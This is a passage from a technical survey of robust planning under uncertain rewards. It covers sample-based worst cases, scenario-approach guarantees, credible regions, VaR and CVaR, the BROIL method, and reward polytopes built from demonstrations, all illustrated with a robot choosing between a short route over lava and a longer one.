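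By symmetry, the answer has a probability of one half under the normal prior. Learning it therefore nearly doubles the density far down the lower tail, and the probability of a weight below −4 rises from 2.3% to 4.5%. The robot is right to worry more about lava, but the prior still determines how fast the minimum falls as more samples are drawn. To thin out the lower tail, the planner needs evidence that lava is not too bad, such as a person accepting one lava cell to save ten steps.

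### The route example with N samples

The robot takes the short route if none of N independent draws is below −4. Under the normal posterior, the chance of this is 0.977^N.

| Samples N | Expected lowest weight | Chance of the short route | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.08 | 79% | −4.82 |
| 30 | −4.09 | 50% | −5.99 |
| 100 | −5.02 | 10% | −7.60 |
| 1,000 | −6.48 | practically 0 | −8.00 |

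The last column averages over the random draws and the true weight, assuming that the posterior is right. The short route is worth −4 on average and the long route −8, so going from 10 samples to 1,000 lowers the robot's average score by more than 3 points, even though nothing about lava changes between the rows.

Suppose instead that the robot receives new evidence. Someone who knows the terrain estimates the lava weight at 0, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 2. The posterior's standard deviation falls from 2 to 1.41, and the probability of a weight below −4 falls from 2.3% to 0.23%. With 100 samples, the robot takes the short route in 79% of runs instead of 10%. Increasing the sample to 1,000 cancels this effect and returns the figure to 10%.

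The shape of the tail affects this choice less than the first table suggests. The power-law posterior puts 2.0% of its probability below −4, close to the normal's 2.3%, so the robot has an even chance of taking the short route at 34 samples instead of 30. The uniform posterior has no probability below −3.46, so a robot that uses it crosses the lava however many samples it draws.

### What a larger sample guarantees

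A larger sample also gives a stronger guarantee about new draws. In the scenario approach, engineers optimize a design against randomly drawn conditions. The approach's main theorem limits how often a new draw from the same distribution will be worse than all the draws they planned for.

In reward terms, let t* be the worst-case return that the planner computes from N independent posterior samples, and let μ* be the feature expectations of its plan. The plan's risk V is the posterior probability of a reward under which the plan earns less than t*:

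V = P(w·μ* < t*).

V depends on which samples the planner happened to draw. Calafiore and Campi prove that its average over all possible samples satisfies

E[V] ≤ d/(N + 1),

where d is the number of variables in the optimization.

For the proof, suppose we draw N + 1 rewards, leave one out, and plan with the other N. The plan can do worse than t* under the omitted reward only if including that reward would have changed the solution. Calafiore and Campi call the constraint from such a reward a support constraint and show that a convex problem with d variables has at most d of them. (In a linear program, for example, d constraints are enough to fix the optimal corner, and removing any of the others changes nothing.) So the plan can do worse than t* for at most d of the N + 1 choices of omitted reward. Since the draws are interchangeable, the chance that the plan does worse than t* under a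 new reward is at most d/(N + 1).

Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, go beyond the average. For any risk level ε between 0 and 1, they prove that

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^{N−i},

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The right-hand side is the chance that an event of probability ε happens fewer than d times in N tries. The two sides are equal for problems that always have exactly d support constraints, so nobody can improve the bound without assuming more about the problem.

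The theorem assumes independent draws, a convex problem and a unique solution, although a fixed rule for breaking ties can replace uniqueness. It assumes nothing about the shape of the posterior, so the same bound holds for the uniform, normal and power-law columns above.

With k features, the theorem's d is k + 1, however large the environment is. The max-min linear program has a variable for every state-action pair, possibly millions, and the theorem would be useless if d had to count them all. But the sampled rewards constrain only t and μ, and two policies with the same μ earn the same return under every reward. The planner can therefore treat the problem as choosing a point μ from the set of achievable feature expectations, which is convex if policies may randomize. This leaves k numbers for μ and one for t.

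Carè, Garatti and Campi (2011), in *Randomized min-max optimization*, get the same count by working with the min-max problem directly. They show that a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k describes the risk exactly or bounds it. Its mean is (k + 1)/(N + 1).

With 10 features, d is 11, so the average risk is at most 11/31, or 35%, with 30 samples, 11% with 100, and 1.1% with 1,000. Bounding the risk for the planner's own sample with near certainty, instead of on average, takes more draws. For d = 10, Campi and Garatti calculate that 581 samples keep the risk at or below 5% with 99.999% confidence. A risk of 1% takes 2,942 samples, and 0.1% takes 29,513.

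The required number of samples, N, is thus nearly proportional to 1/ε. Campi and Calafiore point out in *Decision making in an uncertain environment* that N grows only with the logarithm of the inverse failure probability, so a planner can choose a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ without drawing many more samples. The probability cannot be 0, because an unlucky sample is always possible.

In the route example, d = 2, because the robot can only mix its two routes, so a single number, the probability of taking the short one, determines μ. Counting the two features, steps and lava, would suggest d = 3. With d = 2 and 30 samples, the average risk is at most 2/31, or 6.5%. The actual average is 2.7%. In half of the runs the robot takes the long route, which always returns exactly −8 and so carries no risk. In the other half it takes the short route, and the probability that the lava weight is below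 the lowest sample averages 5.4%.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem limits how often the true return is below t*, but not how far below it can be. For a plan that crosses one lava cell and has been tested against 1,000 samples, the probability of a weight below the median lowest draw is 0.07% under either the normal or the power-law posterior. Weights below that draw average about −6.9 under the normal posterior, where the median lowest draw is −6.4, and about −20 under the power-law posterior, where it is −13.4.

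The probability in the theorem is also calculated under the planner's posterior. If the lava weight's true standard deviation is 3 but the planner samples with 2, the chance of a weight below −6.4 is 1.7%, about 24 times the probability under the posterior. Campi and Calafiore consider two people who assign different probabilities to the same events. If the second never gives an event more than α times the probability that the first gives it, a risk of ε for the first is at most αε for the second. No such α exists here, because the ratio of the wider normal density to the narrower one grows without limit in the tail. The guarantee is weakest where the posterior probabilities of rare, very bad rewards are wrong, and for undetermined weights those probabilities come directly from the prior.

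Convexity can also fail, for instance if the planner has to commit to a single route. Garatti and Campi (2023) extend the theory to non-convex problems. A simpler argument is enough when there are only a few policies. For one fixed policy, the posterior probability of a return below the sampled minimum exceeds ε with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. For M policies, the chance that this happens for any of them is at most M(1 − ε)^N. With two routes and 100 samples, there is at most a 1.2% chance that either route has more than a 5% posterior probability of a return below its sampled minimum.

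*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) applies the scenario approach to a related problem, in which the planner is unsure how the environment behaves. It shows that replacing the sampled constraints with more conservative ones does not raise the probability of a violation. This result helps when a planner can only estimate how well a policy performs in each sampled case.

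A planner can also measure the risk of a finished plan. Calafiore and Campi suggest drawing a fresh batch of samples and counting how often the plan does worse than t*. About 26,500 fresh draws estimate the risk to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. This takes far less computation than planning with that many samples, since each check is one multiplication of w by μ*. The fresh draws must stay out of the uncertainty set, because adding them would lower t* and the planner would have to start again.

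### The number of samples as a risk level

Read backwards, the bound on the average risk shows what a choice of N implies. A planner that wants an average risk of at most ε needs about

N = d/ε − 1

samples. With 10 features, choosing 100 samples means accepting a bound of 11%. With 50 features, the same 100 samples give a bound of 50%, so a sample size copied from one project to another can stand for a very different attitude to risk. With 50 features and 50 samples the bound is 51/51, which guarantees nothing.

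Hahami and colleagues describe reward model ensembles of three to ten members as typical, while the language model trained against them can vary its responses in far more than ten ways. With so few members, the theorem would give no limit on how often another reward model would score the trained policy below the ensemble's minimum, even if the members were independent posterior samples.

In most calculations with random samples, a larger N only reduces noise. The mean of the sampled returns settles as N grows, and so does a quantile, such as the return that 5% of samples fall below. A designer used to such calculations might raise N from 100 to 10,000 for accuracy and get a much more cautious robot. Campi and Calafiore call the risk level a "tuning knob" for the designer to set. A designer who takes the minimum over as many samples as the computer can handle also sets the risk level, but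 does so implicitly.

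## Cutting off the tail: credible regions, plausibility cut-offs and tail averages

A planner can also set its risk level explicitly, by choosing what share of the posterior to guard against and either dropping the rest or averaging over the tail. With the risk level fixed, drawing more samples mostly makes the answer more accurate rather than more cautious.

### Credible regions

A credible region is a set of rewards that holds a stated share of the posterior probability, say 95%. Many sets do, so the planner needs a rule for picking one. The usual choice is the highest-density region, which contains every reward whose posterior density is above a threshold, chosen so that the total probability is 95%. No other set with the same probability has a smaller volume.

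If the posterior is normal with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, the region is an ellipsoid:

(w − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − m) ≤ r².

With k weights, the left-hand side has a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom, so r² is the 95% quantile of that distribution.

To find a policy's worst case, write w = m + Σ^(1/2)u, where u can be any vector of length at most r. Then

w·μ = m·μ + u·(Σ^(1/2)μ).

The last term is lowest when u has length r and points in the opposite direction to Σ^(1/2)μ, which gives

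min w·μ = m·μ − r √(μᵀΣμ).

The square root is the standard deviation of the policy's return under the posterior. The planner therefore subtracts r standard deviations from the mean return, much as a planner with N samples subtracts roughly √(2 ln N) of them. But r depends on the number of weights:

| Uncertain weights k | r for a joint 95% region | Lowest lava weight in the route example |
|---|---|---|
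| 1 | 1.96 | −3.92 |
| 2 | 2.45 | −4.90 |
| 3 | 2.80 | −5.59 |
| 10 | 4.28 | −8.56 |
| 50 | 8.22 | −16.4 |

The radius grows because each independent direction adds about 1 to the squared distance of a typical draw from the mean. With 50 weights, most draws are about 7 standard deviations from the mean, and a region that holds 95% of them has to reach further.

As a result, adding an uncertain weight can change the robot's route even when that weight affects neither route. If only the lava weight is uncertain, its lowest value in the region is −3.92 and the robot takes the short route. If the designer adds a second uncertain weight, for sand, the lowest lava weight drops to −4.90 and the robot takes the long route, although neither route crosses any sand and nothing about the lava or the routes has changed.

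A planner that has only samples can rank them by posterior density, which MCMC already computes up to a constant, and drop the lowest 5%. This works well with one or two weights, where the worst case soon settles near the edge of the region. It hardly helps with 50 weights, because a draw that is extreme in one direction has only slightly lower density than a typical draw. Among 10,000 draws, the cut keeps the one that is worst for a given policy about two times in three. As more samples are drawn, the worst case therefore keeps falling almost as if the planner had dropped nothing, towards a floor 8.2 standard deviations below the mean.

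### The guarantee needs a smaller set

With 95% probability, the true returns of all policies are simultaneously at least as high as their worst cases over the credible region. But the planner carries out only one policy. For a single fixed policy, the return is normally distributed, so it has a 95% chance of being above the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations. The probability that it falls at least 8.2 standard deviations below the mean is about 10⁻¹⁶.

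Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, make this argument for planners that know the rewards but are unsure of the transition probabilities. It is simpler for rewards. For a policy with feature expectations μ, let g(μ) be the 5% quantile of w·μ under the posterior. The worst case over a closed set W is a lower bound on the true return with 95% probability exactly when W contains at least one reward with

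w·μ ≤ g(μ).

If W contains such a reward, the worst case is at most g(μ), and the true return is at least g(μ) with 95% probability. If W contains none, the worst case is above g(μ), and the true return is at least the worst case with less than 95% probability.

For a single policy, W could be one sufficiently bad reward. The planner does not know which policy it will choose, so it needs a set that works for each policy separately. With a normal posterior, the ellipsoid with r = 1.645 is such a set, however many weights there are. It contains about 56% of the posterior probability with 3 weights, but only about 3 parts in 10²³ with 50. With 50 weights, the true reward is therefore almost certainly outside the set, but the guarantee for the chosen policy still holds because most of the directions in which the true reward is extreme make little difference to that policy.

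In a Bayesian analysis, the planner can safely choose its policy after looking at the set, because the evidence is fixed and the policy depends on that evidence, not on the unknown true reward. This argument fails if the evidence varies, as it does when one asks how often a method would succeed across many datasets.

The condition on W carries over to rewards in full, and some of Petrik and Russel's difficulties disappear. A policy's return is not linear in the transition probabilities, so they have to guarantee the inequality separately for every state and action, dividing the allowed 5% failure probability among all the pairs. Their algorithm alternates between planning and rebuilding the set, and may never terminate. In an earlier version of the work, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, Russel and Petrik (2018) attribute the remaining caution partly to this division and partly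 to letting the worst case differ independently from state to state. When the rewards are uncertain and the transitions are known, the planner needs only one inequality for the whole policy.

Their measurements don't carry over directly, but they show the effect. In a test with one decision and 200 simulated datasets, the bounds were meant to fail about 5% of the time. Bounds from credible regions never failed, so they were too cautious, while sets fitted to the planner's own values failed 5% of the time. On full planning problems, neither kind ever failed, so even the fitted sets were larger than necessary.

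*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) shows that when transition probabilities have an approximately normal posterior, a credible region must be wider than the smaller set in at least one direction, by a factor equal to the ratio of the two multiples. For rewards, the corresponding ratio is 1.7 with 3 weights and 5.0 with 50.

In the inventory problem, planning with the 5% quantile directly achieved a 5% quantile return of 458, compared with 370 and 199 for two standard credible regions. A credible region with an optimized shape reached 454, so the region's shape affected the return in this problem more than the choice between using a region and using the quantile directly.

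### Keeping the most plausible models

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies a plausibility cut-off to whole world-models. Its idealized agent has a countable list of models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the full history so far. The agent adds models to its set in descending order of posterior probability until their total probability exceeds a chosen number β. It then plans for the worst model in the set. If a mentor (a person or a policy known to be safe) might do much better than this worst case, the agent may let the mentor choose the next action.

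The theorem does not establish a 95% chance of safety when β = 0.95. A model could match the true one until some event E that has never happened, then give zero reward, the lowest possible in this setting, forever afterwards. Until E happens, both models predict every observation equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same, just as training without lava leaves the lava weight undetermined.

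A model with posterior probability above 1 − β is always in the set, because the models outside it have less than 1 − β between them. While the model with the catastrophe is in the set, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then either finds a better action or defers to the mentor. The model's probability can drift as observations come in, but the chance that it ever falls to 1 − β is at most (1 − β)/p, where p is its prior probability. So with probability at least

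1 − (1 − β)/p,

the agent never causes E for the first time on its own.

If p is one in a million, β = 0.95 guarantees nothing, and a 99% guarantee requires β = 1 − 10⁻⁸. The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it, which is a big advantage. But the prior has to assign enough probability to a model of the catastrophe. E must also be simple enough to compute, or that model will not be on the list.

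Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability that it asks for help falls to zero, so extreme caution need not make the agent perform badly in the long run. But computing the agent's behaviour is intractable except for very simple lists of models.

Likewise, a set that holds a share β of a reward posterior can't leave out an entire group of rewards whose total probability is above 1 − β. A designer who wants to guard against some kind of disaster should therefore choose β based on how probable the posterior makes that disaster, and a conventional figure such as 95% may be far too low.

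### Value at risk

A planner can also cut off the tail of a policy's returns instead of the tail of the rewards. Let X = w·μ be the return of a fixed policy when w comes from the posterior. The value at risk, or VaR, at level α is the highest number that X reaches with probability at least α:

VaR_α[X] = sup{x : P(X ≥ x) ≥ α}.

At α = 0.95 this is the 5% quantile. (Some papers count from the other end and write 0.05 for the same level.)

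With a normal posterior, the 95% VaR is the mean return minus 1.645 standard deviations, so maximizing it is the same as planning with the small ellipsoid. *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) studied this kind of planning. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the normal case is a second-order cone program, a convex problem that solvers handle efficiently, but the problem is NP-hard for general reward distributions.

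Brown and Niekum estimate VaR from samples in a way that allows for the number of draws. They sort N sampled losses from smallest to largest and take the one in position

Nα + z √(Nα(1 − α)) − 1/2,

rounded up, where z = 1.645 gives 95% confidence that the estimate is not too optimistic. Applied to returns at α = 0.95, this picks the second lowest of 100 draws, the 40th lowest of 1,000 or the 465th lowest of 10,000. The robot takes the long route in about two thirds of runs with 100 draws but almost never with 1,000. Here extra samples reduce caution, because the planner needs a smaller margin for sampling error.

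VaR does not measure how bad the tail is. Suppose crossing some terrain leads to a loss of 100 with probability 4% and no loss otherwise. The 95% VaR is 0, and it would still be 0 if the possible loss were a million.

VaR can also penalize hedging. Suppose two plans cross different terrains of this kind, each bad independently of the other, so that each plan has a VaR of 0. There is a 7.7% probability that exactly one terrain is bad, in which case a planner that tosses a coin between the plans has an expected return of −50. The VaR of the coin toss is therefore −50, worse than that of either plan. No fixed uncertainty set could produce this ranking, because the worst case of a mixture of two policies over a set is always at least as good as the average of their separate worst cases.

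### Averaging the tail

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return in the worst 1 − α of cases. For a continuous distribution,

CVaR_α[X] = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α[X]].

Each terrain plan now has a 95% CVaR of −80, since the worst 5% of cases consist of the 4% with a reward of −100 and another 1% with a reward of 0. The coin toss has a CVaR of about −52, so maximizing CVaR favours the hedge.

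The formula above needs care when the posterior is a list of samples, because the cut may fall in the middle of one. A definition that works for any distribution is

CVaR_α[X] = max over c of ( c − E[max(0, c − X)] / (1 − α) ).

The best c is the VaR. The second term subtracts the average shortfall below it, scaled up because only a fraction 1 − α of cases is in the tail.

With a normal posterior, CVaR is the mean return minus 1.755 standard deviations at the 90% level, 2.063 at 95% and 2.665 at 99%. The table applies both measures to the lava weight under the three posteriors from the previous section. The robot takes the short route when the resulting value is at least −4.

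| Measure | Uniform | Normal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR, 95% | −3.12 | −3.29 | −2.72 |
| VaR, 99% | −3.39 | −4.65 | −5.24 |
| CVaR, 90% | −3.12 | −3.51 | −3.36 |
| CVaR, 95% | −3.29 | −4.13 | −4.47 |
| CVaR, 99% | −3.43 | −5.33 | −8.09 |

Under the normal posterior, the robot takes the short route with VaR at 95% or CVaR at 90%, and the long route with VaR at 99% or CVaR at 95%. It switches at about 97.7% for VaR and about 94.2% for CVaR, so a 95% level means quite different attitudes to risk depending on the measure.

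At the 95% level, the power-law posterior has the mildest VaR of the three but the harshest CVaR, because CVaR reflects the heavy tail and VaR does not. CVaR therefore depends more on the shape of the prior's tail than VaR does, though still much less than a minimum over many samples.

### CVaR as a worst case

CVaR looks like an alternative to worst-case planning, but it is worst-case planning with a particular set. Let w₁, …, w_N be posterior samples, and let an opponent choose shares q₁, …, q_N that are non-negative, sum to 1 and obey

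q_i ≤ 1/((1 − α)N) for every i.

The opponent minimizes the weighted average of the returns, Σ q_i (w_i·μ), by putting the maximum share on the worst sample, then on the next worst, and so on until the shares add up to 1. With 100 samples and α = 0.95, no share can exceed 1/5, so the opponent puts 1/5 on each of the five worst samples. The result is the average return of those five samples, which is the CVaR.

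Because returns are linear, the opponent is really choosing one averaged reward, Σ q_i w_i. CVaR is thus the minimum of w·μ over the set

C = { Σ q_i w_i : q_i ≥ 0, Σ q_i = 1, q_i ≤ 1/((1 − α)N) }.

C depends on the samples and α but not on the policy, so maximizing CVaR is max-min planning with C as the uncertainty set. At α = 0, every share must equal 1/N, so C contains only the sample mean. When α is at least 1 − 1/N, the limit no longer binds, so C is the full convex hull of the samples and the planner again takes the minimum over them.

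*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same identity to uncertainty about trajectories instead of rewards. *Constructing uncertainty sets for robust linear optimization* shows more generally that every coherent risk measure corresponds to an explicit uncertainty set. A risk measure is coherent if it satisfies a short list of axioms, one of which rules out the penalty for hedging. CVaR is coherent, but VaR is not.

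Penalties outside this class need not correspond to any set of rewards. For example, Hahami and colleagues subtract the variance divided by 2β, where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point. Doubling μ doubles the worst case over any fixed set but quadruples the variance, so no fixed set of rewards reproduces their variance penalty.

For a fixed α, the set C converges as N grows. A single extreme draw can move one of C's corners by only a fraction 1/((1 − α)N) of the draw's distance, which shrinks to zero. In the limit, C consists of every average obtainable by reweighting the posterior without multiplying any region's probability by more than 1/(1 − α). This requires only that the posterior have a finite mean.

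If the posterior is normal, the limit is again an ellipsoid, with radius r = 2.063 at the 95% level. The radius is the same for 3 weights as for 50, so adding an irrelevant weight for sand does not change the robot's route.

For the lava weight, the average of the five lowest of 100 draws is about −4.03 in expectation, and the average of the 50 lowest of 1,000 is about −4.12, close to the limit of −4.13. But the single lowest draw keeps falling as the number of draws grows. With 2,000 draws, sampling noise still gives the estimated CVaR a standard error of about 0.11, so the robot takes the short route in roughly 13% of runs. With 10,000 draws, it does so in less than 1% of runs. These figures assume independent draws.

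### Planning with CVaR

Brown and colleagues turned this into a planning method in 2020, called BROIL after the initials of the paper's title. Its objective is a mix of the mean and the CVaR, with a share λ between 0 and 1 for the mean. The planner solves a linear program, where w̄ is the average of the sampled weights:

```
maximize    λ (w̄·μ) + (1 − λ) ( c − Σ_i s_i / ((1 − α)N) )
subject to  s_i ≥ c − w_i·μ,  s_i ≥ 0    for each sample i = 1, …, N
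            and the constraints on μ and x from the max-min program
```

Each s_i is the amount by which the return under sample i falls short of c. This program adds only one variable per sample to the max-min program. The researchers report solving problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

Mixing in the mean shrinks the set C toward w̄ by a factor of 1 − λ. At α = 0.95, λ = 0.04 is enough to send the robot back to the short route, since 0.96 × −4.13 is about −3.96. At α = 0.99, λ has to be about 0.25. The two parameters partly substitute for each other, so α alone does not determine how cautious the planner is, and a designer needs to report both.

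In the machine replacement problem, where planning with the mean never replaces a part, Brown and colleagues used 2,000 sampled rewards and α = 0.99, so the CVaR was the average over the 20 worst samples. With λ = 0, the planner always replaced parts in the oldest of the four states and sometimes in the second and third. Intermediate values of λ gave policies that greatly improved the CVaR with a small loss in average return.

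The second test was a gridworld with white and red cells whose rewards were unknown. The planner was given one demonstration, which reached the exit using only white cells. It did not directly show what to do when starting in the top right corner, where the shortest path crosses red cells. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards from the posterior and set α = 0.95, so the CVaR averaged over the 100 worst.

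They compared BROIL with LPAL, Syed and colleagues' 2008 linear program, which plans for the worst case without a posterior. The LPAL policy always avoided red cells, but it tried to match the demonstration's feature counts exactly, so it acted very randomly and sometimes took a long time to reach the exit. With λ = 0, the BROIL planner took a shortcut through one red cell. Red cells might have a very negative reward, but white cells might too, and the shortcut crosses fewer cells.

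A second version of BROIL measures each return relative to the demonstrator's. With λ = 0, this planner avoided red completely, because any reward that heavily penalizes red also makes the demonstrator look good by comparison. As with samples, changing the zero point changed the plan even though the posterior stayed the same.

Both versions of BROIL had better returns than LPAL across the posterior samples, and the version measured against the demonstrator beat LPAL on both average return and CVaR. This evidence is limited because the comparison used the posterior that BROIL optimizes and LPAL ignores, which favoured BROIL. The comparison still shows that a max-min planner with a poorly chosen set can lose average return without gaining safety. Brown and colleagues warn that BROIL is robust only to the uncertainty in the learned posterior and does not guarantee safe behaviour.

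### Larger problems

The linear program requires a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements by improving the policy in small steps. At each step, the learner runs its current policy, scores the recorded trajectories under every sampled reward, and finds the cut-off c. It then changes the policy to do better on average, with extra weight on the rewards under which the return is at or below c. Scoring the same trajectories under many rewards takes more computation but no extra experience.

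In one simulated task, a robot had to reach a goal past a grey region whose value was uncertain. Crossing it was slightly favourable on average but had a 5% chance of being disastrous. With a high λ the robot went straight through, and with a low λ it took a longer path around almost all of the region.

In another task, a robot had to collect trash and stay out of a grey border area. It learned from only three comparisons between human demonstrations.

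| Planning method | Pieces of trash collected | Steps in the grey area |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward of the posterior | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Mixture of mean and CVaR (λ = 0.8, α = 0.95) | 8.4 | 0.1 |

Here caution improved performance as well as safety. Staying in the white area was correlated with good demonstrations, so the mean reward gave it about as much weight as picking up trash, and a robot optimizing the mean had little reason to do anything else. But under many of the sampled rewards, being in the white area was bad. A robot that also had to do reasonably well under those rewards could not do so by staying there, so it picked up trash.

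The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because Javed and colleagues report its result for the best λ they tried. On an Atari boxing game, again with the best λ, the method scored 23.9, while none of the five alternatives scored above 1.7.

Training could become unstable when λ was close to 0. In the grey-region task, the policy trained with λ = 0 did worse than the one trained with λ = 0.2 on both average return and CVaR, the quantity it was supposed to maximize. Javed and colleagues suspect the cause is the abrupt cut-off, since a reward drops out of the CVaR part of the update as soon as the return under it rises above c. But they got similar results with a smooth risk measure in place of CVaR, so the cause remains uncertain.

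## Building a polytope of feature weights from demonstrations and answers

Credible regions and tail averages both need a posterior. A planner can do without one if it uses the evidence to rule out rewards instead of assigning them probabilities. When each piece of evidence gives a linear inequality on the feature weights w, the weights that satisfy all the inequalities form a polytope, and the planner plans for the worst-case weights in it.

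### From evidence to inequalities

Suppose an expert's feature expectations are μ_E. If the planner assumes that the expert behaves optimally, the true weights satisfy

w·μ_E ≥ w·μ for every achievable μ.

If a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, the comparison gives a single inequality, w·φ(A) ≥ w·φ(B), where φ is now the total of each feature along the trajectory. A direct answer bounds one weight, for example w_i ≥ b.

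In the route example, both demonstrations and answers can give a lower bound on the lava weight w. If an optimal expert takes the short route when the long one is available, then −4 + w ≥ −8, so w ≥ −4. If a person says they would cross one lava cell to save three steps, then w ≥ −3.

Demonstrations and comparisons don't fix the scale of the weights. If w satisfies their inequalities, so does 10w, and a policy with a negative return under w has ten times that return under 10w. The planner therefore needs outer bounds on the weights. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives an example in which, without outer bounds on the rewards, every policy can fall arbitrarily far short of the best one in a new environment. The example uses a family of rewards under which all policies are equally good in the environment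 where the expert acted, so the demonstration cannot rule out any of these rewards.

The bounds should also exclude w = 0. Every policy earns 0 under that reward, so the worst-case value can't exceed 0, and an excellent policy may tie with a harmless one. A designer can exclude it by fixing the total of the weights, or by fixing one weight they are sure of. The route example fixes the reward per step at −1, which also sets the unit, so a lava weight of −3 means "as bad as three steps".

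### Known signs and a fixed total

Syed and Schapire assume that the feature weights are non-negative and sum to 1, which means the designer has to define each feature so that more of it is never bad. This assumption is strong but often easy to meet. In their driving simulator, for instance, the features reward speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

The demonstrations put no inequality on w in this construction. They supply the zero point, because the planner maximizes its worst-case advantage over the expert:

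min over w of w·(μ − μ_E) = min over i of (μ_i − μ_E,i).

The best value of this objective is never negative, since the planner can always copy the expert. If some policy beats the expert on every feature, the planner prefers it to copying the expert, however poor the expert is.

Syed and Schapire tested this with an expert that drove slowly, tried to hit other cars and left the road. Their planner drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. It drove the same way without an expert, so all the useful information came from the known signs of the feature weights. When the expert drove fast and ignored collisions, the planner matched its speed and cut collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 per second. An earlier method that only matches the expert's feature expectations copied both experts, including their collisions.

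If the designer does not know a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire suggest including both the feature and its negative. Putting half the weight on each gives a reward of zero, so the guaranteed advantage over the expert drops to 0. To avoid falling below 0, the planner has to match the expert exactly on that feature, because either more or less of it might be worse. If every sign is unknown, the planner has to match the expert on every feature.

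LPAL, Syed and colleagues' linear program, solves the same problem directly:

```
maximize    B
subject to  B ≤ μ_i − μ_E,i     for each feature i
            and the constraints on μ and x from the max-min program
```

The method works less well when the expert is far from optimal. Syed and colleagues tested it with three driving experts, each optimal on one feature and mediocre on the other two. They averaged the returns over 10,000 random weight vectors. MWAL is the slower game-playing algorithm from the earlier paper.

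| What the expert does best | Expert | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Both algorithms have the same guarantee. But no policy can beat the expert on a feature where the expert is already optimal, so B cannot be above 0, and every policy that at least matches the expert on all three features is optimal for the linear program. The solver may return any of these policies. MWAL starts by optimizing an equal mixture of the features and then shifts weight toward those on which it does worse than the expert, which probably explains why its policies do well across the features. A designer using the linear program could get a similar effect by adding a small multiple of the average return to the objective.

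### Rewards consistent with an expert

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, use the demonstration to shape the set itself. They allow the expert to be imperfect by up to ε, so the set contains every w in a box, with each weight between −1 and 1, that satisfies

w·μ_E ≥ w·μ − ε for every achievable μ.

Two experts' inequalities can come from different environments, as long as both environments use the same features. The planner can then intersect the sets of weights that satisfy each inequality and plan in a third environment.

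Each possible policy adds one inequality, so there are far too many to list. To test a candidate w, Huang and colleagues compute the best policy for w in the expert's environment. If it beats the expert by more than ε, they reject w, and the inequality for that policy also rules out many other candidates. They prove that a planner with such a test can find the max-min policy in polynomial time, but the exact method is slow in practice.

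Their practical algorithm simulates a repeated game between a planner and an opponent. In each round, the planner finds the best policy for the sum of the opponent's past rewards plus random noise, and the opponent finds the worst consistent reward for the sum of the planner's past feature expectations plus noise. The average of the planner's policies approaches the max-min policy, with error shrinking in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. On a 50 × 50 grid with 25 features, the algorithm took about 325 rounds and 55 minutes on a desktop computer.

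In the environment where the expert acted, planning with this set improves little on imitating the expert. The expert's policy is within ε of the best one under every reward in the set, so its worst case is also within ε of the max-min value. Huang and colleagues give an example with ε = 25, in which the expert's route earns 100 under one reward and 70 under another, and an alternative earns 90 under both. The max-min planner chooses the alternative, which raises the worst case from 70 to 90. The planner can gain more than ε only in a new environment.

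In the main experiment, an expert crossed a 10 × 10 grid with four kinds of terrain, and the planner then crossed a 50 × 50 grid that also had a fifth kind. With ε = 0.5, the planner avoided the unknown terrain completely over 100 runs and otherwise favoured the same terrain as the expert. A planner that assigned the fifth terrain a random weight between −1 and 0 often crossed it. When 10% of moves went in a random direction, the cautious planner kept further from the unknown terrain but could not avoid it entirely. The experiment measured only time spent on each terrain, so it doesn't show how much reward the detours would lose if the unknown terrain were harmless.

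In a second experiment, the planner became less cautious as it received more evidence. The task was to balance a pole on a cart that could roll over a blue zone on the left or a yellow zone on the right. One expert had practised with only the blue zone, where each step gave a reward of −2, and the other with only the yellow zone, where each step gave +2. When the planner learned from only the first expert, it stayed in a narrow range between the zones. After Huang and colleagues added the second expert, it also moved into the yellow zone.

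The box in their general formulation includes w = 0, which demonstrations cannot exclude because every expert is optimal when the reward is always zero, so the guaranteed return cannot be positive. If ε is positive, demonstrations also cannot exclude rewards so close to zero that the returns of all policies differ by less than ε. The value of ε is therefore meaningful only once the designer has fixed the scale of the weights.

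### Several imperfect demonstrators

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study what such intersections can recover when no demonstrator is optimal. Each demonstrator k has a declared limit ε_k on how far it falls short of the best policy. The rewards for all state-action pairs are non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes the scale.

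They also avoid the endless list of inequalities. For weights w and a demonstrator with feature expectations μ_E, the condition is that some vector v, with one entry per state, satisfies

```
v(s) ≥ w·φ(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s,a) v(s′)     for each s and a
Σ_s p(s) v(s) ≤ w·μ_E + ε
```

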